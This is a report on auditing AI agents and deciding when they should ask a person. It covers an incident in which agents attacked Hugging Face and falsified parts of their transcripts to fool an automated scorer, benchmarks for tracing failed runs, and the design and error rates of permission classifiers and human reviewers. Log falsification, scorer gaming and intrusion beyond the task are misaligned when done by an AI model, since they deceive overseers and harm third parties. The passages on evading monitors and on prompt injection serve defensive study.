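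| | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts | No attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see |
| Records concerned | About 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied | The logs that reach OpenAI's automated graders and monitors |
| Qualification | Every case they found was a small test and easy to spot, but subtler ones could have escaped them | The statement covers only the attempts that OpenAI observed |

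Both can be true if the transcripts the investigators read and the logs the graders read are different records of the same runs. Neither document explains how the two relate. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was outside their remit. At least 96 transcripts had clear signs of falsification. OpenAI could probably settle the matter by publishing a comparison of those transcripts with what its graders received for the same runs.

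The incident fits the older theory fairly well. The false passages that the investigators found were false when they were recorded, so a hash chain would have preserved them along with everything else. The investigators found no case in which an agent successfully changed its transcript afterwards, though they couldn't rule it out. Some agents realised that they could edit or delete logs inside their own environment, but that these weren't the authoritative copy. This supports keeping the authoritative copy outside the agents' environment.

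At least 20% of the agents in the dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In every case that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agent's written reasoning was about deceiving an automated scorer, not people, and OpenAI also found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. The agents mistakenly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved the task, which gave them a motive to tamper. Other agents could have the same motive wherever their success depends on what a log contains, so a company that grades its agents by their logs will probably need to protect those logs better.

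### Finding the step that went wrong

An accurate and complete log can still be thousands of entries long. In the task researchers call "failure attribution", a person or program is given the log of a failed run and must identify the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose error caused the failure.

Maria's payment shows how this definition works and where it is awkward. Reading the email was not an error. Proposing a payment to the new account and Maria's approval of it were both errors, but the proposal came first, so it is the decisive step. The company might still gain more from fixing the approval, for instance by showing Maria that the account differs from the one on file.

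Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) started this line of research with *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. They collected failure logs from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together, and labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure. Their dataset, Who&When, has 184 labelled runs. They then had language models search each log by reading it all at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly narrowing the search to half of what remained.

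The best results were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2% in identifying the step where it occurred. Some methods did worse than random guessing. Even o1 and DeepSeek R1, among the strongest reasoning models of the time, were not accurate enough for practical use. Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures are a baseline and a poor guide to what current models can do.

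The large gap between the two figures comes partly from how they are measured. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* points out that one agent may act many times in a run, so a guess can have the wrong step but the right agent. In a team of three agents, picking one at random is right a third of the time. An investigator who learns only that the accounts agent was responsible knows little more than the company could already read in its log.

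Much of the work in 2026 has gone into better tests. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that human labels are expensive because experts have to read each run. The labels are also debatable. *CatchBench* (2026) cautions that a run may contain poor steps besides the one people marked as decisive, and cites TRAIL, a collection in which annotators found 841 errors in 148 runs, nearly six per run. An early error can also make later steps look wrong, which makes the original error harder to find.

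The failures in Who&When Pro have known causes, so nobody has to judge what went wrong. Researchers took successful runs, inserted a known error at a known step in each, and kept the result only if the run then failed. *ReCast* (2026) describes the resulting 12,326 failed runs, which span 15 agent frameworks and 18 kinds of error. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, or simply different, so a method that does well on them still has to be tested on ordinary failures.

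*ReCast* trains a method on the 6,257 text-only runs in this set and holds out about a fifth for testing. It keeps all runs of the same task on one side of that split, so the method can't score well by remembering tasks from training. *DeFA* (2026) tests on both kinds of data, using all 184 runs from Who&When and 300 from Who&When Pro. Every method in its comparison uses the same underlying model, so a stronger model can't explain a better score.

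Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the papers count different things as correct. *DeFA* reports accuracy for finding the exact step, for coming within one step and for coming within three. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also reports a score that accepts near misses. *RecordRoute* (2026) is stricter and counts an answer as correct only if it gets the agent, the step and the kind of error right.

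In a run of 50 steps, a random guess hits the exact step where the error occurred 2% of the time, but lands within three steps of it about 14% of the time. The precision needed depends on the purpose. Reading seven entries instead of 50 saves an investigator most of the work, but a program that automatically undoes everything after the error needs the exact step.

A more serious limitation for safety is that these benchmarks consist of runs already known to have failed at their task. Maria's agent was told to pay an invoice and paid it, so its run would have counted as a success until the real supplier complained. A method could score perfectly on all of these benchmarks and still miss a harmful action in a run that seemed to go well.

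### Two reconstructions of one attack

The Hugging Face attack is a harder and more realistic case than any benchmark. Two groups reconstructed it from different records.

Hugging Face, the victim of the intrusion, recovered some of the agents' logs while it was stopping the attack. It found them on an outside server that the agents had used as a base. It then matched them with logs from its own platform to produce *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a timeline from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. An accompanying replay gives the exact count as 17,613 actions, or one every 22 seconds on average. Fortune (2026) reported that most of them failed, according to the company.

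Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI agents to establish the order of events from the log, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. It had first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests, which contained real attack commands, because the filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. It advises others to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident.

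Wijk and colleagues worked from records that OpenAI supplied. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files.

| | Hugging Face | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main records | About 17,600 actions, plus the company's own logs | About 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages and files |
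| Agents' reasoning | Not part of the platform logs | Included |
| AI model used for the analysis | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Known gaps | Only the actions it could recover; some encrypted material still unread | Slightly less than 10% of the agents' activity on the board |

The figure in the bottom right corner comes from a check of 100 randomly chosen messages. The investigators searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts, many of which had small gaps, contained a little over 90% of that activity.

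The investigators' first set of transcripts was much less complete. OpenAI had selected about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method likely to overrepresent the attackers and leave out agents that used the board for something else. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for any agent that had used the main board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the first set. The investigators say the additional visits substantially deepened their understanding. Whoever selects the logs can therefore influence the findings, even if they don't alter any entries.

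The two reconstructions agree on the broad route. The agents first took over a third party's server, then got into Hugging Face through its processing of datasets and moved on through its internal systems. The reconstructions differ on the motive. Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test, according to a summary reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Wijk and colleagues thought the agents were mainly after clues about the scorer, and found that many of the agents were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution.

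The second account is probably more accurate because it draws on the reasoning the agents wrote while they worked. The commands alone would look much the same under either motive. Written reasoning can be misleading, but here it comes from many agents and matches the messages they sent each other.

The platform logs had also not shown whose agents these were, and Hugging Face still didn't know which model had attacked it when it published its disclosure on 16 July. Making the connection took records from both companies. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had left on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account in its own investigation.

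### When AI models read the logs

Both groups relied on AI models to read for them, and the most detailed criticism of this comes from Wijk and colleagues themselves. They give three reasons for concern:

- Their analysis agents made errors and poor judgments, some of which went unnoticed for a long time. The agents also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself hard to check.
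- GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The report may therefore be too charitable about the agents' deceptions, or exaggerate how well they coordinated.
- The model could have lied. Roughly 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators were using a participant in the incident to investigate it. They noticed no lies, but weren't confident that they would have.

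Small misunderstandings can last a long time under these conditions. The agent that started the message board had named itself after its task, PHASEONE, but until their third visit the investigators thought the word referred to a phase of some large project.

They reply that the investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time they had. A rough calculation supports this. They describe the transcripts as often many millions of tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain about a billion words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 65,000 hours to read them, or more than 30 working years.

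The same reply is weaker for Hugging Face. At a minute per action, reviewing 17,613 actions would take about 290 hours, which eight people could manage in a week. Using AI for the first pass made sense because a week is far too long during an attack. But once the attack is over, people can review a log of that size in full, or at least check every action that succeeded. A full review would also provide an error rate for the analysis agents, which the disclosure doesn't give.

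The reply justifies using AI models to analyse a log as large as OpenAI's, but gives no reason to trust their findings. Wijk and colleagues accept this and say they are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. They think a reasonable person with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors their analysis agents made.

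Investigators can still measure how much to trust the models. If people check 100 randomly chosen claims from an AI-written analysis and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of its claims are wrong. This method is good at detecting common errors but not rare ones. It would almost certainly miss a crucial message that the model had overlooked among 70,000, because the claims wouldn't mention it.

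A second model helps with some of the remaining problems, especially if it comes from a different company and had no part in the incident. Two models may share blind spots because developers train them on similar text, but a model with no connection to the attackers is less likely to favor them. The Hugging Face timeline served as an unplanned, partial check of this kind on the later investigation.

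Better logs would also leave less for a model to infer. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct those. They also had to work out which agents wrote and read each message, and they relied heavily on these connections to reconstruct what happened. A provenance log would have recorded when each action happened and who wrote and read each message, and ordinary software could then have traced an action back to the message that prompted it.

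## When should an agent stop and ask a person?

People can use a log to find out why Maria's payment went to the wrong account, but only after the money has gone. To prevent such a loss, the harness has to pause the agent and refer the action to a person before it runs. Each referral takes up someone's time, so the harness can't refer every action.

### The basic rule

Whether a question is worth asking depends on four quantities:

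- *p* is the chance that the proposed action is harmful.
- *L* is the loss if a harmful action goes ahead.
- *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful action.
- *c* is the cost of interrupting the reviewer.

If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it asks, the company always pays *c* and still suffers the loss when the reviewer misses the danger, so the expected cost is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Asking is cheaper when

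*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose an agent wants to change a live database. The chance of harm is 0.001, and the loss would be $50,000. A reviewer catches 90% of harmful changes, and each interruption costs $10. Asking prevents an expected loss of 0.001 × 0.9 × $50,000 = $45, which is more than the $10 cost, so the agent should ask. If the other figures stay the same, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm exceeds 1 in 4,500.

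If a recent backup limits the loss to $5,000, the expected saving from a review falls to $4.50, and the agent should go ahead without asking. An inattentive reviewer also reduces the saving. In a test reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), people caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, a review would save $6.80 without the backup, which is less than it costs.

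The rule leaves out the loss when a reviewer wrongly refuses a harmless action, which a company can add to *c*. It also treats *c* as fixed, although *c* rises when one person supervises many agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents that share a supervisor in this way. An agent that lacks some information can search for it, continue with other work or ask the supervisor, and each question uses attention that other agents may need. Once the agent has no other work left, the number of failed searches determines whether it should search again or ask. Giving the agent more work that it can do alone can make it ask sooner, presumably because it can do that work while it waits for the answer.

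### Five kinds of trigger

Nobody knows *p* exactly for a particular tool call, and *L* is often a guess. A trigger is a practical substitute that picks out calls where *p* or *L* is probably high.

| Trigger | When the harness pauses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | The action is of a listed type, such as irreversible, external or financial | Nobody can list every dangerous action |
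| Classifier's verdict | Another model judges the call dangerous | The classifier can misread what the user wanted |
| Model's own uncertainty | The model has low confidence in its choice | Models can be confident and wrong |
| Forecast | The run is likely to reach an unsafe state | Someone has to define the unsafe states |
| Count of refusals | Earlier checks have refused several calls | Actions that the checks miss don't count |

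A harness can combine several conditions for asking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has an agent ask if its estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. Any one condition is enough, so an agent must ask before permanently deleting a file even if it is 99.9% confident. This fits the basic rule, because a large enough *L* can justify asking even when *p* is tiny.

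Fixed lists are the simplest triggers and the easiest to check, but the text of a command may not show what it does. A list of words such as "delete" would not have caught the `npm run db:push` command that emptied Lemkin's database. Users also weaken lists to avoid interruptions. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking them, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow any Python program.

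### The model's own uncertainty

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a version of the basic rule for an agent that estimates its own chance of being right. The agent should ask when that estimate is below 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error), which is the basic rule with a perfect reviewer (*d* = 1). If an error costs four times as much as asking, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% confident.

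The researchers tested eight language models on decisions such as predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel. The prompt usually stated how accurate a simple prediction would be, and they worked out the accuracy at which each model would ask a person half the time. For GPT-5-mini this was 53%. For two other models the fitted figure was above 100%, so those models tended to ask even when a prediction was very reliable. Models also overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%).

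Stating the costs and allowing more reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's share of correct decisions about asking from 64.7% to 87.1%. Training a smaller model to calculate the expected cost raised its share to almost 100%, but only when the prompt stated the accuracy. Without that number, which a working agent seldom receives, the model made one up and its score fell to about 84%. The models tested are well behind the best current ones, so their exact thresholds matter less than the finding that model size and family did not predict them. A company therefore has to measure the threshold of the model it uses.

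### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that makes use of a model's confidence without assuming that it is accurate. It compares the model's past confidence with known correct answers and sets a threshold from the result. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that plan with a language model. Their system, KnowNo, has to handle instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when a metal bowl and a plastic one are both on the counter. It works as follows:

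1. The language model lists four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model assigns each option a probability.
3. Before deployment, people label the correct option in 400 example scenarios. The program scores each scenario as one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option, so a high score means a bad miss.
4. The researchers choose an acceptable failure rate, say 15%. They sort the 400 scores and take the 341st smallest, because 401 × 0.85 rounds up to 341. Suppose that score is 0.7.
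5. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If exactly one remains, it acts. Otherwise it asks a person.

If the model gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal bowl 35%, both options remain and the robot asks. If it gives them 90% and 5%, the robot picks up the plastic bowl.

The threshold works because a new scenario from the same source as the 400 examples is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 401 scores. Its chance of being among the lowest 341 is 341/401, just over 85%, and in those cases the correct option stays on the robot's list. This 85% is an average over possible sets of examples, so Ren and colleagues tighten the threshold until the guarantee holds for 99% of such sets. For tasks with several steps, they score the whole sequence by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step.

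With a worse model, the guarantee still holds, but the robot asks for help more often. In a kitchen task with a target of 85%, the robot needed help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM-2L and would have needed it in 86% with GPT-3.5.

The guarantee can therefore hold even when the robot does little alone. Ren and colleagues report that a robot arm sorting toy food with a target of 75% completed 74% of the tasks but asked for help in 92% of them. A simpler method with no guarantee completed 72% and asked for help in every task. Without help, the arm completed 38%. Across the experiments, KnowNo reduced the amount of help by 10–24% compared with other methods. All of this assumes that the person answers correctly, so *d* is again 1.

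Later work moves from robots to software agents. In *ReDAct* (2026), a small model hands a step to a larger, more reliable one when it is too uncertain. This saves a person's time but leaves the review to the larger model. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) scores whole trajectories and favours a threshold that keeps risk low enough while sending less work to people. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) considers an agent paying an invoice and sets a separate threshold for each kind of field, such as the recipient or a credential, so a suspicious account number still raises an alarm when the rest of the payment looks normal.

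Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, use a related method for agents that operate a phone. A trained model scores the risk of each proposed tap or typed entry. The program then chooses the highest risk threshold at which

(harmful actions executed in the examples + 1) ÷ (number of examples + 1) ≤ the risk budget.

With 999 examples and a 1% budget, the threshold can let through at most nine harmful actions. Feng and colleagues say this limits harm to 1% of the actions the agent executes on its own, but their formula divides by all proposed actions. If the agent executes only half of what it proposes, up to 2% of the executed actions could be harmful.

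A bigger problem is that dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, an agent that never asks meets a budget of 1%. A budget of one in 100,000 would force the agent to ask about some actions, but the formula would require at least 99,999 labelled examples, even if none of the executed actions was harmful.

### When the guarantee lapses

These guarantees depend on exchangeability, which means that the new cases and the examples could swap places without changing the probabilities. Using the agent for a different kind of task or changing the model's settings can violate this. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the tasks and trained models the same but varied settings such as temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, and quantization, which stores a model's numbers less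 precisely to save memory. Across eight models and twelve configurations, they found that tests using the same settings as those used to set the threshold can substantially overstate how often the correct answer stays on the list after deployment. An engineer who switches to a cheaper configuration may therefore have to set the threshold again.

An attacker who chooses the input causes a more serious violation, because the new score is no longer equally likely to rank anywhere among the old ones. The attacker benefits most from inputs that make the model confidently wrong, since the agent then won't ask a person. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, found that coverage calibrated to 90% fell to 74% when the model read other agents' unanimous wrong answers.

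Defenders can include attacked inputs among the calibration examples. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) showed that a suitable choice of these inputs keeps coverage close to the target over a range of attack strengths, but defenders must anticipate the attack reasonably well. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* does not claim a guarantee if conditions change but the thresholds stay the same.

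An uncertainty trigger therefore works better for honest ambiguity than for fraud. It could make the accounts agent ask which of two similarly named suppliers Maria meant. It would be much less reliable against the email with the new bank details, because an attacker may have written it to leave no doubt about which account to pay.

### Forecasting an unsafe state

Some dangers build up over several steps that are harmless individually. For example, a household robot that turns on the stove and then leaves the kitchen to fetch a parcel may break a rule against leaving the stove unattended for more than ten minutes. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tries to predict such violations.

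An expert defines the unsafe state and the facts that matter, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and how long it has been away. Each combination of facts is one state. The program then counts how often the agent moved from one state to another in recorded runs. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and moved to "stove on" 31 times, so the estimated probability of that move is about 17%. These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.

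The chain gives the probability of ever reaching the unsafe state. Suppose the robot is out of the kitchen with the stove on. At each step, it has an 80% chance of returning, a 10% chance of staying away within the limit and a 10% chance of exceeding the limit. If *x* is the chance that it exceeds the limit before it returns, then *x* = 0.1 + 0.1*x*, so *x* is about 11% and the chance of a safe return is about 89%. A monitor that requires at least a 90% chance of a safe return would intervene now, while the robot still has time to go back.

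Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested two responses with a household agent in simulation. "Stop" ends the task, and "reflect" adds a warning to the agent's prompt and lets it continue. They did not test asking a person, though the design allows it.

| Response | Required chance of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
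| Stop | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Reflect | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest stopping rule prevented most unsafe runs, but also most of the useful work. The warning did better on both measures than stopping at 50%. One run in seven was still unsafe with the warning, which only helps if the agent acts on it. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, so a current model might respond to the warning differently.

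The program also predicted traffic violations and collisions in a driving simulator, whose software did not use a language model. It gave some warning before every violation. At a required safety level of 30%, it raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned up to 15.84 seconds ahead. But in one of the seven scenarios it warned only 0.01 seconds ahead, which is useless because the program takes about 0.1 seconds to run. At a level of 50%, the false-alarm rate was 75%. At 70%, the program gave its longest warning, 38.66 seconds, but also raised an alarm on every safe drive.

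Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 recorded runs per scenario or task, but by their own analysis, they needed at least 185 in driving and 530 in the household to certify the forecasts. A chain that omits an important fact will make bad forecasts however many runs it is built from. Experts can define an unattended stove fairly easily, but defining in advance every unsafe state that a coding agent could reach is much harder. This is one reason to have a model judge each action instead.

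### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026 and has since made it the default for Claude Code on most individual and team plans. An action classifier replaces most permission prompts. The harness sorts tool calls into three tiers:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read and search files, run without a check. So do calls that match the user's own narrow rules.
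2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. The remaining calls go to the classifier. They include shell commands, web requests, edits outside the folder and the launch of further agents.

The harness suspends any user rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, including rules for commands that start with `npm run`. The command that emptied Lemkin's database would therefore have gone to the classifier even if he had allowed all `npm run` commands. The default rules also block changes to production databases, but the classifier would still have had to recognise that this command would make such a change.

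Both stages of the classifier receive the same material. The fast stage answers only yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags a call, the slower stage reasons through the case before deciding. The fast stage clears most calls, which makes careful reasoning practical for the rest.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the results of its tools. A prompt injection would arrive in those results, for example in a file that tells the agent to send a list of passwords to a web address. The classifier never receives the file, but it can still block the call because the user didn't ask for the passwords to be sent. A separate program scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if the text looks like an attack.

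When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's prose and the tool results, the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things that the user had plainly requested. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar system for the company's coding agent Codex. Its reviewer does receive relevant tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning.

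Anthropic's choice leaves the classifier unable to determine where a value came from. If the agent cancels job "abc123", the classifier can't distinguish an ID the agent looked up from one it invented. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier now blocks a forced deletion of a whole folder if the folder's name came only from earlier command output. The agent can try again with the exact name written out. A provenance log could show where each value came from, but the harness would have to pass that information to the classifier without also passing on hostile text.

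The classifier can block an action because it breaks a limit the user has stated, such as "wait until I review before deploying", and the agent can't lift the limit by deciding that the condition has been met. The freeze that Lemkin declared was a similar limit. But these limits exist only in the conversation, and the harness can lose them when it shortens a long conversation, much as OpenClaw lost the instruction not to act that Huang's researcher had given it. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

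When the classifier blocks a call, the agent gets a refusal and first looks for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user. The limit of three catches an agent that keeps running into the same obstacle, and the limit of twenty catches refusals scattered over a long session.

Codex also stops after three refusals in a row, but its second limit is ten refusals in the last 50 reviews. In a long session, if false alarms alone occurred in 0.4% of calls, Claude Code would reach its limit of twenty refusals after about 5,000 calls, whereas Codex would need a 20% refusal rate over 50 reviews to reach its second limit. Neither limit helps when the reviewer approves a dangerous call.

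When nobody is watching a run, the agent has no user to ask. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either limit. By the autumn, it only blocked the action and let the agent continue, so reaching a limit no longer ends the run or brings in a person.

OpenAI's design sends even fewer questions to people. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative example in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions run inside a sandbox without review. An automated reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses seven. The agent finds a safer alternative in four of the refused cases and asks the user in the other three. The reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions in a synthetic test, but it never examines actions inside the sandbox.

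### Error rates and rare dangers

In its March 2026 tests, Anthropic also tried the classifier on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

| | Ordinary calls blocked (10,000) | Overeager actions missed (52) | Artificial leaks missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower stage can only clear calls that the fast stage has flagged, so it cannot reduce the number of misses. The 52 overeager actions give a range of roughly 9% to 30% for the final miss rate. The leaks give a more precise estimate, but it applies only to artificial cases of one kind.

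These rates may also be out of date. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and now normally runs on Sonnet 5, with many more rules. To reduce mistakes about consent, Anthropic has made leaking data a category that the classifier should never approve, even when the user really did request it. A later section covers the results of tests by outside attackers.

False alarms outnumber catches even more when dangerous calls are rarer than the one in a thousand assumed earlier. Suppose agents make 100,000 tool calls, of which ten are dangerous, and the harness sends every alarm to a person. The table uses the March rates and the earlier figures of $10 per question, a $50,000 loss and a reviewer who catches 90%:

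| What the person reviews | False alarms | Dangerous calls among them | Cost of questions | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every call | 99,990 | 10 | $1,000,000 | $450,000 |
| Calls flagged by the fast stage | about 8,500 | 9.3 | $85,000 | $420,000 |
| Calls flagged by both stages | about 400 | 8.3 | $4,100 | $374,000 |

Reviewing every call costs more than it saves. The full classifier produces about 400 false alarms for eight catches, so only one alarm in 50 is real. Asking a person only about the calls it flags still increases *p* from 0.01% (one call in 10,000) to 2%, and the expected saving per question from $4.50 to about $900.

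The slower stage spares people about 8,100 questions, worth $81,000, but misses roughly one more dangerous call. If missing a dangerous call would cost more than about $87,000, it would be better to send people everything the fast stage flags. Auto mode avoids most of the expense of asking people by returning refusals to the agent, so a false alarm usually makes the agent try again instead of interrupting a person.

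The weakest assumption in the table is that a reviewer who sees 49 harmless calls for every dangerous one will still catch 90% of the dangerous ones. If the reviewer caught only 10%, the questions would still be worth asking, but about seven of the eight dangerous calls the classifier flagged would go ahead.

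## Do people catch the dangerous action when they are asked?

The case for referring an action to a person depends on *d*, the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful one. The worked examples above mostly assumed 90%. A study of 1,053 paid testers that Anthropic published in August 2026 found a much lower rate, 13.6%.

### The 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

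The testers refused the command in 143 cases. Anthropic's action classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Anthropic also reported that the classifier alone stopped 800 commands and the person alone stopped six, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
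| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a person reviewed every call that the classifier allows, they would catch six of the 116 dangerous commands it missed. This would raise the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, but the person would have to look at almost every call the agent makes. If people and the classifier had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. Chance doesn't easily explain a gap that large, so the commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people too.

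Suppose users review only the commands the classifier blocks, and can overrule it. Based on the table, they would approve 800 of the 937 blocked commands, and the combined system would stop only 13% of all dangerous commands. This estimate is too pessimistic, because the testers saw an ordinary prompt, and a warning that an automated check had just blocked the command would presumably get more attention. The estimate is still a good reason not to offer users a one-click override.

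In the earlier database example, a catch rate of 13.6% made a review worth $6.80, less than its $10 cost. To justify that cost, the reviewer has to catch at least 20% of harmful changes. Even early in a session, the testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands, and after 50 or more prompts they caught about 5%. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

Among calls that the classifier has flagged, however, about one in 50 was dangerous in the earlier estimate, so a reviewer who caught only 1% of those dangerous calls would break even. The result is therefore a strong argument against asking people about every action, but a much weaker one against asking them at all.

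### Doubts about the study

The testers had nothing of their own to lose. Someone who approves a deletion in a throwaway environment may be right that little is at stake, and might check a command more carefully if it affected their own company's data. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

Anthropic was also defending a product decision, since it published the figures in the post that announced auto mode as the default. The counts may still be right, but the post leaves out two numbers needed to interpret them. It doesn't give the number of different commands, so the 937 blocks may be many repetitions of a few cases. It also omits how often the testers refused harmless prompts, which matters because a tester who refused one prompt in seven at random would have caught about 14% of the dangerous ones.

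The commands were "clearly dangerous", which probably made them easier for a classifier to catch. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on tasks where the user's intent was clear but the permitted scope was not. They found a miss rate significantly higher than the 17% Anthropic had reported in March, partly because some file edits never reach the classifier. The 89% is therefore best read as a figure for obviously dangerous commands. People may well do worse on ambiguous commands too, but this study can't show whether they do.

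Fatigue may not fully explain the fall from 17% to 5% either, because testers who got through more than 50 prompts in a session could have been the ones who clicked fastest all along.

An independent experiment from the same month found a far higher catch rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 proposed actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling. The 34 participants who were asked to approve or reject every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions and approved 94.1% of the actions the task required.

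Even that figure may be a little low. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Of the 34 participants, 30 approved it, and many real users would welcome such a call. Excluding that action, the participants blocked about 68%.

People clearly can catch unwanted actions, but how often they do seems to depend heavily on the conditions. Anthropic's professional testers did badly, but they met only one dangerous command in a whole session, whereas more than a third of the prompts shown to Yan's participants deserved a refusal. Yan's participants also had no other work to do, and each prompt described the action in plain language, with the amount, recipient or data involved. A company should check which situation its reviewers are in before using either catch rate in its own calculation.

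### What users do on their own projects

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August figures (the March figure was 93%). An approval rate can't measure vigilance unless we know how many prompts deserved a refusal, though people often cite such rates as proof of carelessness. If one call in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts.

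When Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time, 13 times the rate at which they reject single commands. So they are willing to disagree with the agent. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer another design or have thought of something else to add. The 39% is therefore evidence that people read plans, but it doesn't show whether they find the dangerous steps.

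Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let everything run without approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

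That is plausible, but there is little evidence that this kind of watching prevents harm. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarised the same data as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. The next, at 17%, was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of those corrections may have stopped something dangerous, but the study doesn't report these separately. Users who reach 750 sessions are also a self-selected group, since they liked the product enough to keep using it.

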